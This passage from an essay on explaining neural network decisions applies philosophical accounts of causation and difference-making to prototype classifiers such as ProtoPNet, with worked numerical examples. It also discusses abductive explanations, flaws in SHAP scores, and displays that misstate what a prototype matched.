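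Potochnik also gives an example of an explanation that omits too much. Laura has a genetic variant that makes people more likely to start smoking under social stress. The variant influenced her, but it doesn't explain why she started smoking if the account leaves out her age, her home life and whatever stress came just before her first cigarette. A prototype display can fail in the same way by showing one difference-maker when the decision depended on three.

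The result of the kairetic procedure can depend here on the order of the steps. Suppose someone first loosens the fact about prototype 3 to "above 0.03". The loosened fact no longer guarantees A by itself, but it does when combined with the facts that prototype 1's similarity is at most 0.9 and prototype 2's is at least 0.6. All three facts are true, and the guarantee fails if any one is missing, so prototypes 1 and 2 now appear to be difference-makers even though the network has not changed. Dropping whole features before loosening the rest avoids this and gives the shortest explanation, so it is the sensible order for a display.

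### Why A rather than B

The right explanation also depends on the alternative the questioner has in mind. In another of Potochnik's examples, a vervet monkey runs up a tree after hearing an alarm call. This behavior has three correct explanations, each citing a different cause. The monkey ran up the tree, rather than doing nothing unusual, because another monkey called. It chose the tree over the brush because the danger was a snake and not an eagle. It moved this time, after staying still the time before, because this caller was an adult and the previous one was too young to trust.

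A margin always compares two classes, so it includes this contrast. Suppose the three-prototype network also has a class C, whose weights for the prototypes are 0.4, 0.1 and 1.1. C scores 0.97, so A still has the highest score.

| Prototype | Effect on A's lead over B | Effect on A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.09 | −0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 | +0.84 |
| 3 | +0.55 | +0.05 |
| Total | +0.52 | +0.71 |

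Prototype 3 explains why the network chose A rather than B, and prototype 2 explains why it chose A rather than C. Without prototype 2, C would win by 0.91 to 0.78. A user who asks "why A?" needs to see both prototypes, because each guarantees A's win over only one rival.

Potochnik concludes that the causes an explanation should include depend on the interests of the people asking as well as on causal facts. For a classifier, those interests affect only the choice of rival class, which the designer or user has to make. The weights and similarities then determine which features made the difference.

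### Two features that are each enough

The tests agree about prototype 3 because nothing else could have done its work. They disagree when a decision has more support than it needs. Suppose another network has two prototypes that both represent forked tails, with similarities M1 and M2. A's margin over B is

margin = M1 + M2 − 0.4

where 0.4 is a head start that the network gives to B. Both similarities are 0.8, so A leads by 1.2. Without either one, A still leads by 0.4. Without both, B wins by 0.4.

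Neither tail prototype passes the simple counterfactual test, since removing either one alone does not change the class. A display based on that test would show no evidence for a decision with ample support. Woodward's account handles this case better because X can stand for several variables at once. Setting both similarities to zero changes the class, so the pair is explanatory even though neither prototype is on its own.

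On Mackie's account, each prototype alone guarantees A. Strevens reads the account as making both of them causes, because a cause needs to be an essential part of only one sufficient set. Mackie's own statement is stricter, since he holds that experts who say the short-circuit caused the fire usually also imply that no other sufficient condition, such as an overturned stove, was present. By that standard, neither tail prototype is the cause.

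Strevens tries to explain why such cases seem so awkward. In his example, two people throw scimitars at an intruder at the same moment, and both hit the heart. He reduces the description of each throw to what the death required, which is that a scimitar struck the heart, no matter who threw it. On this account, the throws are neither two separate causes nor a joint one. The corresponding statement for the network is that at least one tail prototype had a similarity above 0.4. An even weaker condition, that the two similarities add up to more than 0.4, would also be enough, and the network actually computes this sum.

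A common source of two features can also make the difference when neither feature does. Mackie describes a cricket team whose wicket-keeper is injured, so he can't bat and a substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, but the injury caused both. If one region of a photograph produces both tail matches, blacking out that region could remove them together and change the class. Testing image regions would then identify deciding evidence that testing prototypes one at a time would miss.

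### Backup causes

Preemption differs from the case of the two scimitars because only one of the candidate causes produces the effect. Strevens imagines a prince who breaks a jar with a cannonball while the sultan's mother stands ready to break it with another if he misses. The simple counterfactual test wrongly implies that the prince's throw made no difference. In later work, Mackie accepted a similar conclusion about criminals whose boss had replacements waiting.

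Strevens thinks that Mackie conceded too much. The prince's throw, the jar's position and the clear path between them guarantee that the jar breaks, without any mention of the sultan's mother. The throw is an essential part of that set, so it is a cause. The mother's readiness to throw doesn't qualify in the same way, because a description in which her ball travels to the jar would be false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* raises a related worry about the kairetic account. Billy's rock shatters a bottle that Suzy's rock would otherwise have shattered. One could perhaps drop Billy's throw from the premises and deduce the shattering from Suzy's throw alone. Strevens's earlier paper contains a reply to such cases: the deduction would need the bottle to be in place when Suzy's rock arrived, but by then it had already shattered.

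ProtoPNet has a simple form of backup because it uses only the highest of a prototype's 49 patch scores, and the next highest replaces that score if it is removed. Suppose the model predicts a certain species whenever one prototype's activation is above 3, and the two highest patch scores are 6 and 5. If a researcher sets the highest score to zero, the activation drops to 5 and the prediction stays the same. The highest-scoring patch therefore fails the simple counterfactual test, although its score is the one that reached the last layer.

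Mackie's test counts both the best patch and the runner-up, since the runner-up's score of 5 guarantees an activation of at least 5. Strevens's requirement that each step mirror the actual process gives a reason to exclude the runner-up, because its score was not passed on. Some components of language models take over when researchers remove others, so ablation can underestimate a removed component's normal role.

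### Objections to the kairetic account

Logic alone can make an irrelevant fact look essential. For example, suppose two premises are true: "prototype 1 has a similarity of 0.9" and "either prototype 1's similarity isn't 0.9, or prototype 3's is 0.5". Together they imply that prototype 3's similarity is 0.5, and so that A wins. The deduction fails without the premise about prototype 1. Strevens blocks this trick by requiring each step to correspond to a real causal link. The network never calculates prototype 3's similarity from prototype 1's, so the deduction doesn't count.

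It is harder to say how far one may weaken a premise. Rocks and sonic booms can both break a window, but "a rock or a sonic boom struck it" seems a poor explanation. Strevens therefore requires the processes covered by a premise to be similar in their fundamental physics. The *Causal Approaches* entry notes that this appears to disqualify many scientific generalizations whose instances have little in common physically. Strevens answers that an explanation may take part of the mechanism for granted, although a deeper one would spell that part out.

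Prototype explanations need the same allowance. "Prototype 3 had a similarity above 0.091" could be true of a photograph with a real forked tail and of one with noise too faint to see. Whether these count as the same kind of evidence depends on the encoder, which the explanation takes for granted. This similarity is enough to account for the predicted class, but it doesn't establish what in the photograph produced the match.

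### What replaces a removed feature

The result of removing a feature depends on the value that replaces it, as with the seabird's forked tail. Setting prototype 3 to zero makes B win, but setting it to 0.45 leaves A ahead by 1.62 to 1.155, which seems to show that prototype 3 made no difference. Both values are consistent with the condition "if prototype 3 had matched less well".

Lewis's preference for the most similar alternative doesn't help here. If the similarity is 0.5, the most similar alternative is 0.499, and A still wins easily. The test would then find difference-makers only in the very closest decisions. Woodward's account handles the example better because it requires only that some intervention change the outcome. On this account, replacing 0.5 with 0.45 shows that the change was too small, and replacing it with zero shows that a larger one is enough.

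Which features count as explanatory depends on which values count as possible. Suppose prototype 3's similarity never falls below 0.2 for any real input, and the other two stay between 0 and 1. A then always beats B by at least 0.12. No similarity affects which of the two wins, and the correct explanation is that, with these weights, B never beats A. Setting prototype 3's similarity to zero would make B win, but the network never reaches that state in use.

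Whether a feature guarantees an output also depends on the range of values the other features can take. Prototype 3 guarantees A because the other similarities can't exceed 1. On ProtoPNet's scale, where a perfect match can score about 9, a similarity above 5.5 to prototype 1 could outweigh prototype 3. A claim that a feature decided the output is therefore incomplete unless it states the replacement value or the range it assumes.

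### Whether these tests apply to neural networks

Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that causal explanations of deep networks fail because nobody can perform the necessary interventions. For example, a study of diet and lifespan misleads if it ignores income, which affects both. A "surgical" intervention would change diet without changing anything that affects lifespan independently of diet. Grimsley thinks this is impossible inside a deep network, because each node's value is too entangled with all the others. He makes an exception for experiments in which researchers altered a network's attention weights.

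The exception is hard to limit to attention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers can intervene anywhere in a network with arbitrarily high precision. For example, software can set prototype 3's similarity to exactly zero without changing the other two, and this affects the class scores only through prototype 3's weights. Altering a feature in an earlier layer changes many later values, but Woodward's definition permits these effects because they lie on the path from the feature to the output.

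This reply leaves two parts of Grimsley's concern unanswered. First, a person can't take in millions of dependencies, even if each is easy to test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that complete knowledge of a network's numbers doesn't amount to understanding it. Second, a precise intervention can create an unnatural state. For example, there may be no photograph that produces a similarity of 0.9 to prototype 1 and zero to prototype 3. This doesn't change how the arithmetic works in a last layer that only multiplies and adds, but when the intervention is in the middle of a deep network, later layers may respond to such a state in ways they never respond to real inputs.

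A different objection is that a model contains no causes at all. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, distinguishes a model from the computer that runs it. The chip's electrical states cause one another, but the model is a mathematical function that any suitable machine could compute. Nothing causes 1.68 to be greater than 1.16. If Buijsman is right, the kairetic account can't be applied to models, because it starts from a list of physical influences and a function has none.

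The verdicts on the prototypes don't depend on this dispute. Buijsman himself holds that outputs still depend on inputs and internal values in ways that support what-if statements, and that changes to a model meet Woodward's conditions once the word "cause" is removed from them. Strevens's procedure can also start from the steps of the computation. Without causation, however, something else must give explanations their direction. For example, a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse, although either can be calculated from the other and the angle of the sun.

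The three-prototype network presents the same problem. Anyone can calculate prototype 3's similarity of 0.5 from the margin of 0.52 and the similarities of prototypes 1 and 2, but the margin doesn't explain that similarity. Buijsman bases the direction of explanation on the order of execution. The program computes the similarities first and uses them to compute the scores. Overwriting a similarity changes the margin, but overwriting the margin doesn't change the similarities.

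### Explanations that predict without describing the computation

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, questions whether explanations need to follow the computation. He is concerned with people who want to judge whether a decision about them was justified. A council that bans tall buildings could publish brain scans of its members, but residents would learn more from two or three stated reasons. Zerilli argues that a brief explanation is often good enough for an automated decision too, if it lets people predict the system's behaviour about as reliably as they can predict human behaviour from human reasons.

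This is a sound defence of brevity. An explanation that mentions only prototype 3 is enough to predict that A will beat B, whatever the values of the other two. Zerilli also recognizes that a short list fails when many features contribute equally to an outcome, because omitting some of them may make predictions unreliable.

His argument is weaker where it allows an explanation to cite something the model didn't use. Like Rudin, he considers a model that predicts reoffending from factors that correlate with race, but not from race itself. He says an explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the risk scores accurately. Yet he also writes that knowing why someone acted requires knowing that the cited factors were "in fact operative", and race was not operative in this model, even if it predicts the scores accurately.

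Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's own. Behavioural faithfulness may be enough for someone who only wants to predict decisions on familiar cases, but not for someone who wants to change a decision or contest the evidence behind it, because altering a correlated factor can leave the output unchanged.

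A display of the closest match can pass Zerilli's test by the same sort of accident. Suppose that in ordinary inputs prototypes 1 and 3 nearly always match together. A user who is told "The network chose A because of prototype 1" could then correctly predict most of its choices between A and B. But if an input matches prototype 1 at 0.9, prototype 2 at 0.6 and prototype 3 not at all, the network will choose B, although the user would expect A.

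## How many features it takes to guarantee a decision

In the three-prototype network, the similarity to prototype 3 guarantees class A whatever the other two similarities are. Anyone can check that by hand, but not for a network with 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes. Researchers in a field called formal explainable AI have developed methods for computing such guarantees. They look for an abductive explanation, which is a set of facts about an input such that every input sharing those facts gets the same output. They usually want a minimal one, like Mackie's minimal sufficient sets. Formally, if a model assigns an input v to class c, a set of features E is an abductive explanation when

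for every possible input x: if x has the same values as v for all features in E, the model assigns x to c

*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a model that predicts from six facts whether a person has a high income. One man is a married high-school graduate who works in sales for 40 to 45 hours a week, and the data list him as a husband. The model predicts a high income. His education, marital status, occupation and relationship guarantee this prediction, regardless of sex and working hours. All four facts are necessary. Without his occupation, for instance, the other three wouldn't guarantee the prediction, because the model would predict a low income if he worked in service.

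For a photograph, the same method would return a set of pixels, which means little to most people, and computing it could take impractically long. In November 2025, Soria and colleagues proposed abductive latent explanations, which instead use prototypes to state facts about the encoder's output, such as "this prototype has an activation of 8".

### Two penguins with the same explanation

Soria and colleagues illustrate the need for such guarantees with a network that has five prototypes and tells emperor penguins from royal penguins.

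| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, image 1 | Activation, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The network predicts royal penguin for image 1, by 115 to 47, and emperor penguin for image 2, by 137 to 115. If only the closest match were displayed, it would be the royal beak, with an activation of 8, for both images. The only evidence shown for image 2 would then support royal penguin, the class that lost.

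The display also implies that no other prototype has an activation above 8, but that is true of both images too, so the user can't tell from anything shown whether the bird is a royal penguin or an emperor.

### Testing the worst case

Soria and colleagues list prototypes in order of activation, starting with the highest. To check whether a list guarantees the class, they look for the activations that would hurt the prediction most while still agreeing with the list. Listed prototypes keep their actual activations, while any other prototype could have an activation anywhere between zero and the lowest activation on the list.

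The algorithm then picks a rival class and assumes the activations most favourable to it. Each unlisted prototype gets its highest possible activation if its weight for the rival is at least as large as its weight for the predicted class, and its lowest possible activation otherwise. If the predicted class still wins, the list guarantees a win over that rival. If not, the algorithm adds the next prototype to the list and tries again. It stops when the predicted class beats every rival (199 in the bird network).

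For image 1, royal's lead over emperor is

10 × royal beak + 15 × royal crests − 10 × emperor beak − 10 × neck patch − 2 × black back

With only the royal beak on the list, the other four activations could be anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case, the crests are at 0 and the other three are at 8, so royal's lead is 80 − 80 − 80 − 16 = −96 and emperor wins. Adding the next prototype, the neck patch, with an activation of 3, means the three not on the list can be no higher than 3. The worst case is then 80 − 30 − 30 − 6 = 14. Royal still wins, so two prototypes are enough.

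The neck patch belongs in the explanation of why the network chose royal, even though it is evidence for an emperor penguin. It shows that the strongest sign of an emperor was weak, and its place in the ranking limits how strong the features ranked below it can be. A user needs to know this limit because the two activations alone don't guarantee the result.

Soria and colleagues also developed a version that uses the distances between prototypes, which are fixed once training ends. With these, knowing a patch's distance from one prototype limits its possible similarity to every other prototype. Suppose a patch of the photograph is 0.2 from a tail prototype, which is 1.0 from a leg prototype. The patch must then be between 0.8 and 1.2 from the leg prototype. Under ProtoPNet's formula, with ε at 0.0001, its similarity to the leg prototype must be between about 0.53 and 0.94.

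Knowing a patch's distances from two prototypes can narrow down its position further, because the patch must lie where two spheres centred on those prototypes meet. Once this version has found a guarantee, it tries removing each fact in turn and keeps only those the guarantee needs. But each fact now concerns one patch and one prototype, so a bird photograph with 49 patches and 2,000 prototypes has 49 × 2,000 = 98,000 possible facts.

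### How many prototypes real networks needed

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, with ten prototypes per class. The table shows how many of the most active prototypes it took, on average, to guarantee the prediction. MNIST contains handwritten digits, the two CIFAR collections contain small pictures of everyday objects and animals, and CUB200 is the collection of 200 bird species.

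| Collection | Prototypes in network | Needed, all predictions | Needed, correct | Needed, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB200 | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

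They compare these numbers with a display of the ten most active prototypes. Because the average exceeds ten on every dataset except MNIST, they conclude that nearly all standard ProtoPNet explanations for these networks are "misleading, or optimistic", meaning that another input could match the explanation and still get a different class.

An average can't show that "nearly all" explanations fail, because a few difficult images can raise it a lot. Correct predictions on Stanford Cars needed 12.3 prototypes on average, so ten may well have been enough for many of them. *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, an earlier workshop paper by Soria, Chihani and colleagues, gives more direct evidence for birds, reporting that the ten most active prototypes were never enough on CUB200.

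That network was only 68 percent accurate and needed 427 prototypes on average. The network in the table was 84 percent accurate and needed 239, and a third with about the same accuracy needed 314. The count therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained. In the workshop paper, Soria and colleagues suggest that the count can be large when the encoder fails to separate the prototypes of different species.

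Wrong predictions needed more prototypes than correct ones on every collection where both occurred. Soria and colleagues suggest that a large count could be used to warn users that a prediction is unreliable. This is plausible because wrong predictions probably tend to have small margins, which a worst case can easily overturn. But the margin is already available without extra computation, so the count would be useful as a warning only if it gave information that the margin doesn't.

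Soria and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could read an explanation with hundreds of prototypes. They regard the length as a finding about the networks, which need many components to guarantee a decision.

### Other prototype networks

In August 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the method to networks that measure similarity differently. TesNet compares the directions of vectors instead of the distance between them. A Gaussian version of ProtoPNet gives each prototype a spread as well as a position. ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its highest similarity, so a prototype that matches the whole background gets a low score. The ranking method works for all three because it needs only the activations and class weights.

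On the bird photographs, guaranteeing a decision took an average of 314 prototypes for ProtoPNet, 95 for the Gaussian version, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. PIP-Net's 18 were 2.3 percent of its prototypes, while ProtoPool's 67 were about 30 percent.

PIP-Net also allows a search that starts from the class weights, because most of them are zero and none are negative. The explanation begins with every prototype that has a non-zero weight for the predicted class, which gives that class's exact score. No activation can exceed 1, so a rival's highest possible score is what it would get if every unlisted prototype were fully present. For example, if the predicted class scores 5 and a rival has only two prototypes, both unlisted, with weights of 4 and 3, the rival could score up to 7 and the prediction isn't yet guaranteed. If the explanation adds that the prototype with weight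 4 has an activation of only 0.1, the rival can score at most 3.4, which rules it out. Many of the facts in such an explanation may therefore be that parts typical of a rival are absent.

Starting from the weights shortened the average explanation from 135 prototypes to 103 on Oxford Flowers and from 131 to 30 on Oxford Pets. On the birds it lengthened the explanation, from 2.3 to 28.1 percent of all prototypes. This may be partly because there are more kinds of bird to tell apart. If an explanation has to rule out each competing class separately, it should need more prototypes when there are more classes. The share was 4.0 percent with 37 breeds of pet, 13.5 percent with 102 kinds of flower and 28.1 percent with 200 kinds of bird.

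### Why the counts may be too high

If the predicted class still scores highest in the worst case, it scores highest for every image that matches the explanation. Failing this check doesn't prove that some matching image would get a different class, because there may be no image that could produce the worst case. The ranking method lets each unlisted activation vary independently, so it allows one prototype to match perfectly while an almost identical one doesn't match at all. It also allows activations of zero, which ProtoPNet's formula never produces.

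The CIFAR-10 results suggest that this matters a great deal. The encoder reduces each small image to a single patch, so each patch-prototype pair corresponds to one prototype. Soria and colleagues needed an average of 41.4 prototypes to guarantee a decision when they used ranking alone, but only 8.7 for the same network when they used the distances between prototypes. That is fewer than the ten in a standard display. The ten most active prototypes may not include the ones needed for the guarantee, but the decisions clearly didn't require an average of 41.

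The fixed order can also make the list longer than necessary. In the three-prototype network, the list starts with prototype 1, which gives A a worst-case lead over B of −0.09. Adding prototype 2 raises the lead to −0.03, which is still negative, so the algorithm adds prototype 3 as well. It returns all three, although prototype 3 guarantees A on its own. Soria and colleagues' proof that their ranked list is as short as possible applies only to lists that follow the order of activation.

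The published numbers are therefore upper limits on how many prototypes a guarantee requires. They show that the standard display comes with no proof that its prototypes are enough. The word "misleading" suggests something further, that a real photograph exists that would match the display and get a different class, and showing this would require finding such a photograph.

Researchers who work with tables of data have a similar problem, because a formal method checks combinations that never occur. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) gives pregnant men as an example. Yu and colleagues shorten explanations by adding background knowledge as rules. In their income example, every husband in the data is married, so an explanation that includes "husband" can omit "married", which reduces the four facts about the man in sales to three.

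Yu and colleagues extract these rules automatically from the training data. A rule that holds for every person in the data could still be false for someone else, so they report the rules each explanation relied on for a person to judge. For prototype networks, the distances between prototypes serve as this kind of background knowledge, but those distances don't show which photographs exist.

Another option is to require the guarantee only for inputs in a dataset. This avoids impossible combinations, but the guarantee doesn't cover images outside the dataset. With prototypes, the facts would have to be ranges such as "at least 8", because two photographs almost never produce exactly the same activation. An exact value would usually match only one photograph in the dataset and so guarantee its class trivially.

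### Comparison with Strevens's procedure

Soria and colleagues don't discuss Strevens, but their method resembles his elimination procedure. Both look for facts that entail the outcome and discard any that aren't needed for the entailment. Both also include facts about what didn't happen. In Strevens's cannonball example, one such fact is that nothing interfered with the ball's path. For the first penguin, the limit of 3 on the unlisted prototypes plays the same role.

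Strevens goes further and makes the remaining facts less specific. The penguin explanation gives the royal beak's activation as exactly 8, but any activation above 6.6 would guarantee the same class if the other facts stayed the same. The user would learn more about what the decision depended on from "above 6.6" than from "exactly 8".

The two approaches also differ when a decision has more support than it needs. In the network with two forked-tail prototypes, each tail alone is a minimal explanation, so an algorithm that returns one explanation will mention only one tail. Strevens's reading of Mackie counts both tails as causes, and formal researchers have an equivalent concept called relevance. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal abductive explanation.

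A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to change the output. In this network, the only contrastive explanation contains both tails, because changing only one can't change the output. Every contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every abductive explanation, so researchers can compute all of one kind from all of the other.

The comparison fails most clearly over how the facts lead to the outcome. Soria and colleagues require only that the facts entail the class, whereas Strevens also requires each step of the deduction to correspond to a real causal process. The distance method deduces one similarity from another, but the network computes each similarity directly from the patch.

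Suppose a prototype has a weight of zero for every class, so it can't affect any score. If it lies close to an influential prototype, knowing the input's similarity to it still narrows the range of possible similarities to the influential one, and the explanation could include it for that reason. The ranking method includes such a prototype whenever the prototype ranks above one that the guarantee needs. An abductive explanation can therefore contain features that help a reader deduce the class but had no effect on it, and Strevens's procedure would exclude those features.

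### Shapley values and irrelevant features

Many widely used methods give every feature a score instead of selecting a set. The best known is SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the payoff when that feature joins the group, averaged over every order in which the features could join. In SHAP, a group's payoff is the model's expected output when only that group's features are known.

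Létoffé and colleagues show that these scores can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. One of their models has two features, each either 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is 1.5 when feature 2 is 1 and −0.5 when feature 2 is 0. When both features are 1, feature 1 alone guarantees the output, so feature 2 is irrelevant.

If all four inputs are equally likely, the expected output is 0.75 before either feature is known. If we learn feature 1 first, the expected output rises to 1, a change of +0.25. If we learn feature 2 first, it rises to 1.25, and learning feature 1 then lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. Feature 1's score is the average of these two changes, which is zero. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is 0.25. The tool would therefore rank feature 2, which made no difference,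 above feature 1, which determined the output.

The same thing can happen in the three-prototype network. For a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Suppose each similarity averages 0.5. For A's lead over B, prototype 1 scores −0.04 and prototype 2 scores +0.01. Prototype 3, which guarantees A, scores zero because its similarity of 0.5 equals the average.

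These scores correctly explain why the output differs from the average output, but that is a different question. A's lead is 0.52, the average lead is 0.55, and prototype 3 contributed nothing to the difference. A user may wrongly read a score of zero as "this feature didn't matter". Létoffé and colleagues have found similar failures in models whose output changes smoothly with the input, so the problem isn't limited to models with abrupt jumps. They argue that researchers should reassess the most significant published conclusions that rely on SHAP.

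Their correction sets the payoff for a group of features to 1 if the group guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. Under this rule, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the two-feature model, feature 1 now scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. In the three-prototype network, prototype 3 gets all the credit.

Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates these corrected scores by sampling. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so a feature it marks as irrelevant may still matter for other inputs. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure that is 0 when the rankings share nothing and 1 when they are identical. They say the results have essentially no correlation. That fits the handwritten digits, where the average overlap was 0.0, and several other datasets, but not the small iris dataset, where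 it was 0.84. Low overlap alone doesn't show which tool is right, since they measure different things, so the case against SHAP rests mainly on the worked examples.

The corrected scores would be less helpful when only a large set of features guarantees the decision. If a bird classification had a single minimal explanation with 200 prototypes, each prototype would score 1/200, whether it contributed most of the margin or almost none.

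## When the picture or text shown is not what the model compared

A guarantee such as "the royal beak has an activation of 8" is about a vector. The words "royal beak" come from the picture that the designer attached to that vector, and the picture can mislead even when the explanation shows the right prototype. In the seabird example, the forked-tail prototype decided the class. Suppose that prototype actually responds to a dark edge against a pale sky, which most tern photographs happen to contain. The numbers and the ablation result would be the same, but a user who reads "forked tail" would learn something false about the decision. Ranking prototypes by contribution can't correct this error, because the error is in how the prototype is described, not in which prototype is selected.

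The error can enter at two steps. A designer has to choose a real example to stand for a learned vector in order to display it, and has to convert a cell of the encoder's grid into an area of the photograph to show where the photograph matched.

### A text that stands in for a prototype

ProtoTEx and Proto-lm display each prototype as the nearest training text, but they compare the input only with the prototype itself, which is a learned vector and not the encoding of any text.

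Suppose each vector has only two numbers, a prototype is at (0, 0), and the training text nearest to it is at (3, 0). There are two new texts, A at (−2, 0) and B at (3, 1).

| New text | Distance from prototype | Distance from displayed text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The network treats A as the better match, but a user who reads the displayed text would expect it to be B.

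Koulogeorge and colleagues call the distance between a prototype and its displayed text the faithfulness gap. They measured it in both networks on two tasks, grading film reviews and classifying cancer research, and found a gap for every prototype. This is unsurprising because a freely learned vector with hundreds of numbers will almost never exactly match the vector of a training text. It matters more whether the gap is large enough to change what the network does.

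Their repair, which moves each prototype onto its nearest training text, gives some evidence on this. In the example, the prototype moves to (3, 0), and B becomes the better match. The display is now correct because the network has changed to match it, and that change can affect accuracy.

ProtoPatient shows the effect most clearly, because the repair changed only its prototypes. In nine of 13 comparisons, its accuracy changed by 1.5 points or less. In the other four, it rose three times and fell once, by 3.3 to 4.3 points. In at least those four cases, the prototypes and the displayed texts were not interchangeable, even though Koulogeorge and colleagues found smaller gaps in ProtoPatient than in the other two networks. They suggest this is partly because each prototype starts as the average vector of its class.

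The repair also needs enough training texts to choose from. When Koulogeorge and colleagues moved many prototypes onto a small sample of texts, accuracy usually fell sharply, probably because many of them had to share the same few texts. With the full training set, the repaired networks did better than the originals on film reviews and tweets from two other collections.

### From a cell to a box

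Each ProtoPNet prototype equals the vector of one cell in the encoder's 7 by 7 grid for a known training photograph. That vector can depend on pixels outside the cell's own square of 32 by 32 pixels, although the usual display assumes that it describes roughly that square. Each convolutional layer computes a value from a small window of the layer before it. Two layers with 3 by 3 windows already draw on 5 by 5 pixels, and dozens of layers can draw on the whole photograph.

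A cell's receptive field is the set of pixels that can influence it. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) reports that in most earlier prototype networks the average receptive field was the entire image. The smallest average, in a version of ProtoPNet, was about 70 percent of the image. Yet the standard display marks only the area with the highest 5 percent of values.

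Carmichael and colleagues describe two mistakes. The match may depend on much more of the photograph than the box contains. The box may also be in the wrong place because, regardless of the encoder's design, enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph assumes that each position in the grid corresponds to the same relative position in the photograph, which need not be true.

*Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how wrong the highlighted position can be. The input is a 3 by 3 image with a 1 in the top-left pixel and 0 everywhere else. The first layer copies each value one step down and one step right, so the 1 moves to the centre. The second layer shifts values in the same direction and shrinks the grid to 2 by 2, which puts the 1 in the bottom-right cell. Enlarging this grid to the size of the image would highlight the bottom right, although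 only the top-left pixel had any effect. Trained encoders are unlikely to shift everything in one direction, but their design doesn't rule out smaller shifts.

### How much the rest of the photograph matters

Sacha, Jura and colleagues measured how much a match depends on pixels outside its box in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023). For each bird photograph, they found the most active prototype and drew the usual box. They then searched for the changes to pixels outside the box that would lower the prototype's activation most. If the match depended only on the boxed area, no such change could affect the activation.

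In the table, "box moved" is 0 percent if the new box exactly covers the old one and 100 percent if the two don't overlap. The repaired networks had the extra training described below. ProtoTree passes each photograph through a decision tree of prototype matches instead of adding up contributions.

| Network | Box moved | Activation lost | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% |
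| ProtoPNet, repaired | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% |
| TesNet, repaired | 9.0% | 0.1% | 82.6% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% |
| ProtoPool, repaired | 30.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% |
| ProtoTree, repaired | 20.7% | 1.7% | 82.9% |

ProtoPNet's best match lost almost a quarter of its activation although nothing in the box had changed. This is close to a worst case, because an algorithm searched for the most damaging changes. Ordinary differences in background would probably matter less. Sacha and colleagues also report that ProtoPNet's accuracy fell to 68.2 percent on the altered photographs. That figure is weaker evidence about the box, because the other prototypes match parts of the bird outside it.

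A misplaced box can also make a sound network look biased. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) compares the usual enlarged grid with two methods that trace a similarity score back through the encoder to the pixels. Relevance propagation divides the score among the values that produced it, layer by layer. SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages this sensitivity over several noisy copies of the photograph.

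With the enlarged grid, 35.4 percent of ProtoTree's prototypes seemed to show background instead of a bird, compared with 8.7 percent with SmoothGrad and 0.5 percent, or a single prototype, with relevance propagation. For matches in new photographs, the shares were 51.9 percent with the enlarged grid and 0.5 percent with relevance propagation. The differences were much smaller for ProtoPNet, probably because its photographs had been cropped around the bird, so a misplaced box was less likely to show background.

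These figures can't all be right about the same network, so the paper tests which method best finds the pixels that matter. The test deletes up to 2 percent of the image, starting with the pixels each method ranks highest, and records how quickly the similarity falls. For every network tested, it fell faster with both tracing methods than with the enlarged grid. The apparent bias in ProtoTree therefore came mostly from the display.

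The same test suggests that a match uses less of the image than a receptive field covering all of it would imply. Deleting less than 2 percent of the pixels removed most of the similarity for ProtoPNet prototypes with one common encoder, as did deleting about 7 percent for ProtoTree. This shows that the matches depended on those pixels, but other pixels can also matter. In Sacha and colleagues' experiment, pixels outside the box could still weaken a match considerably.

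### Matches that people would not recognize

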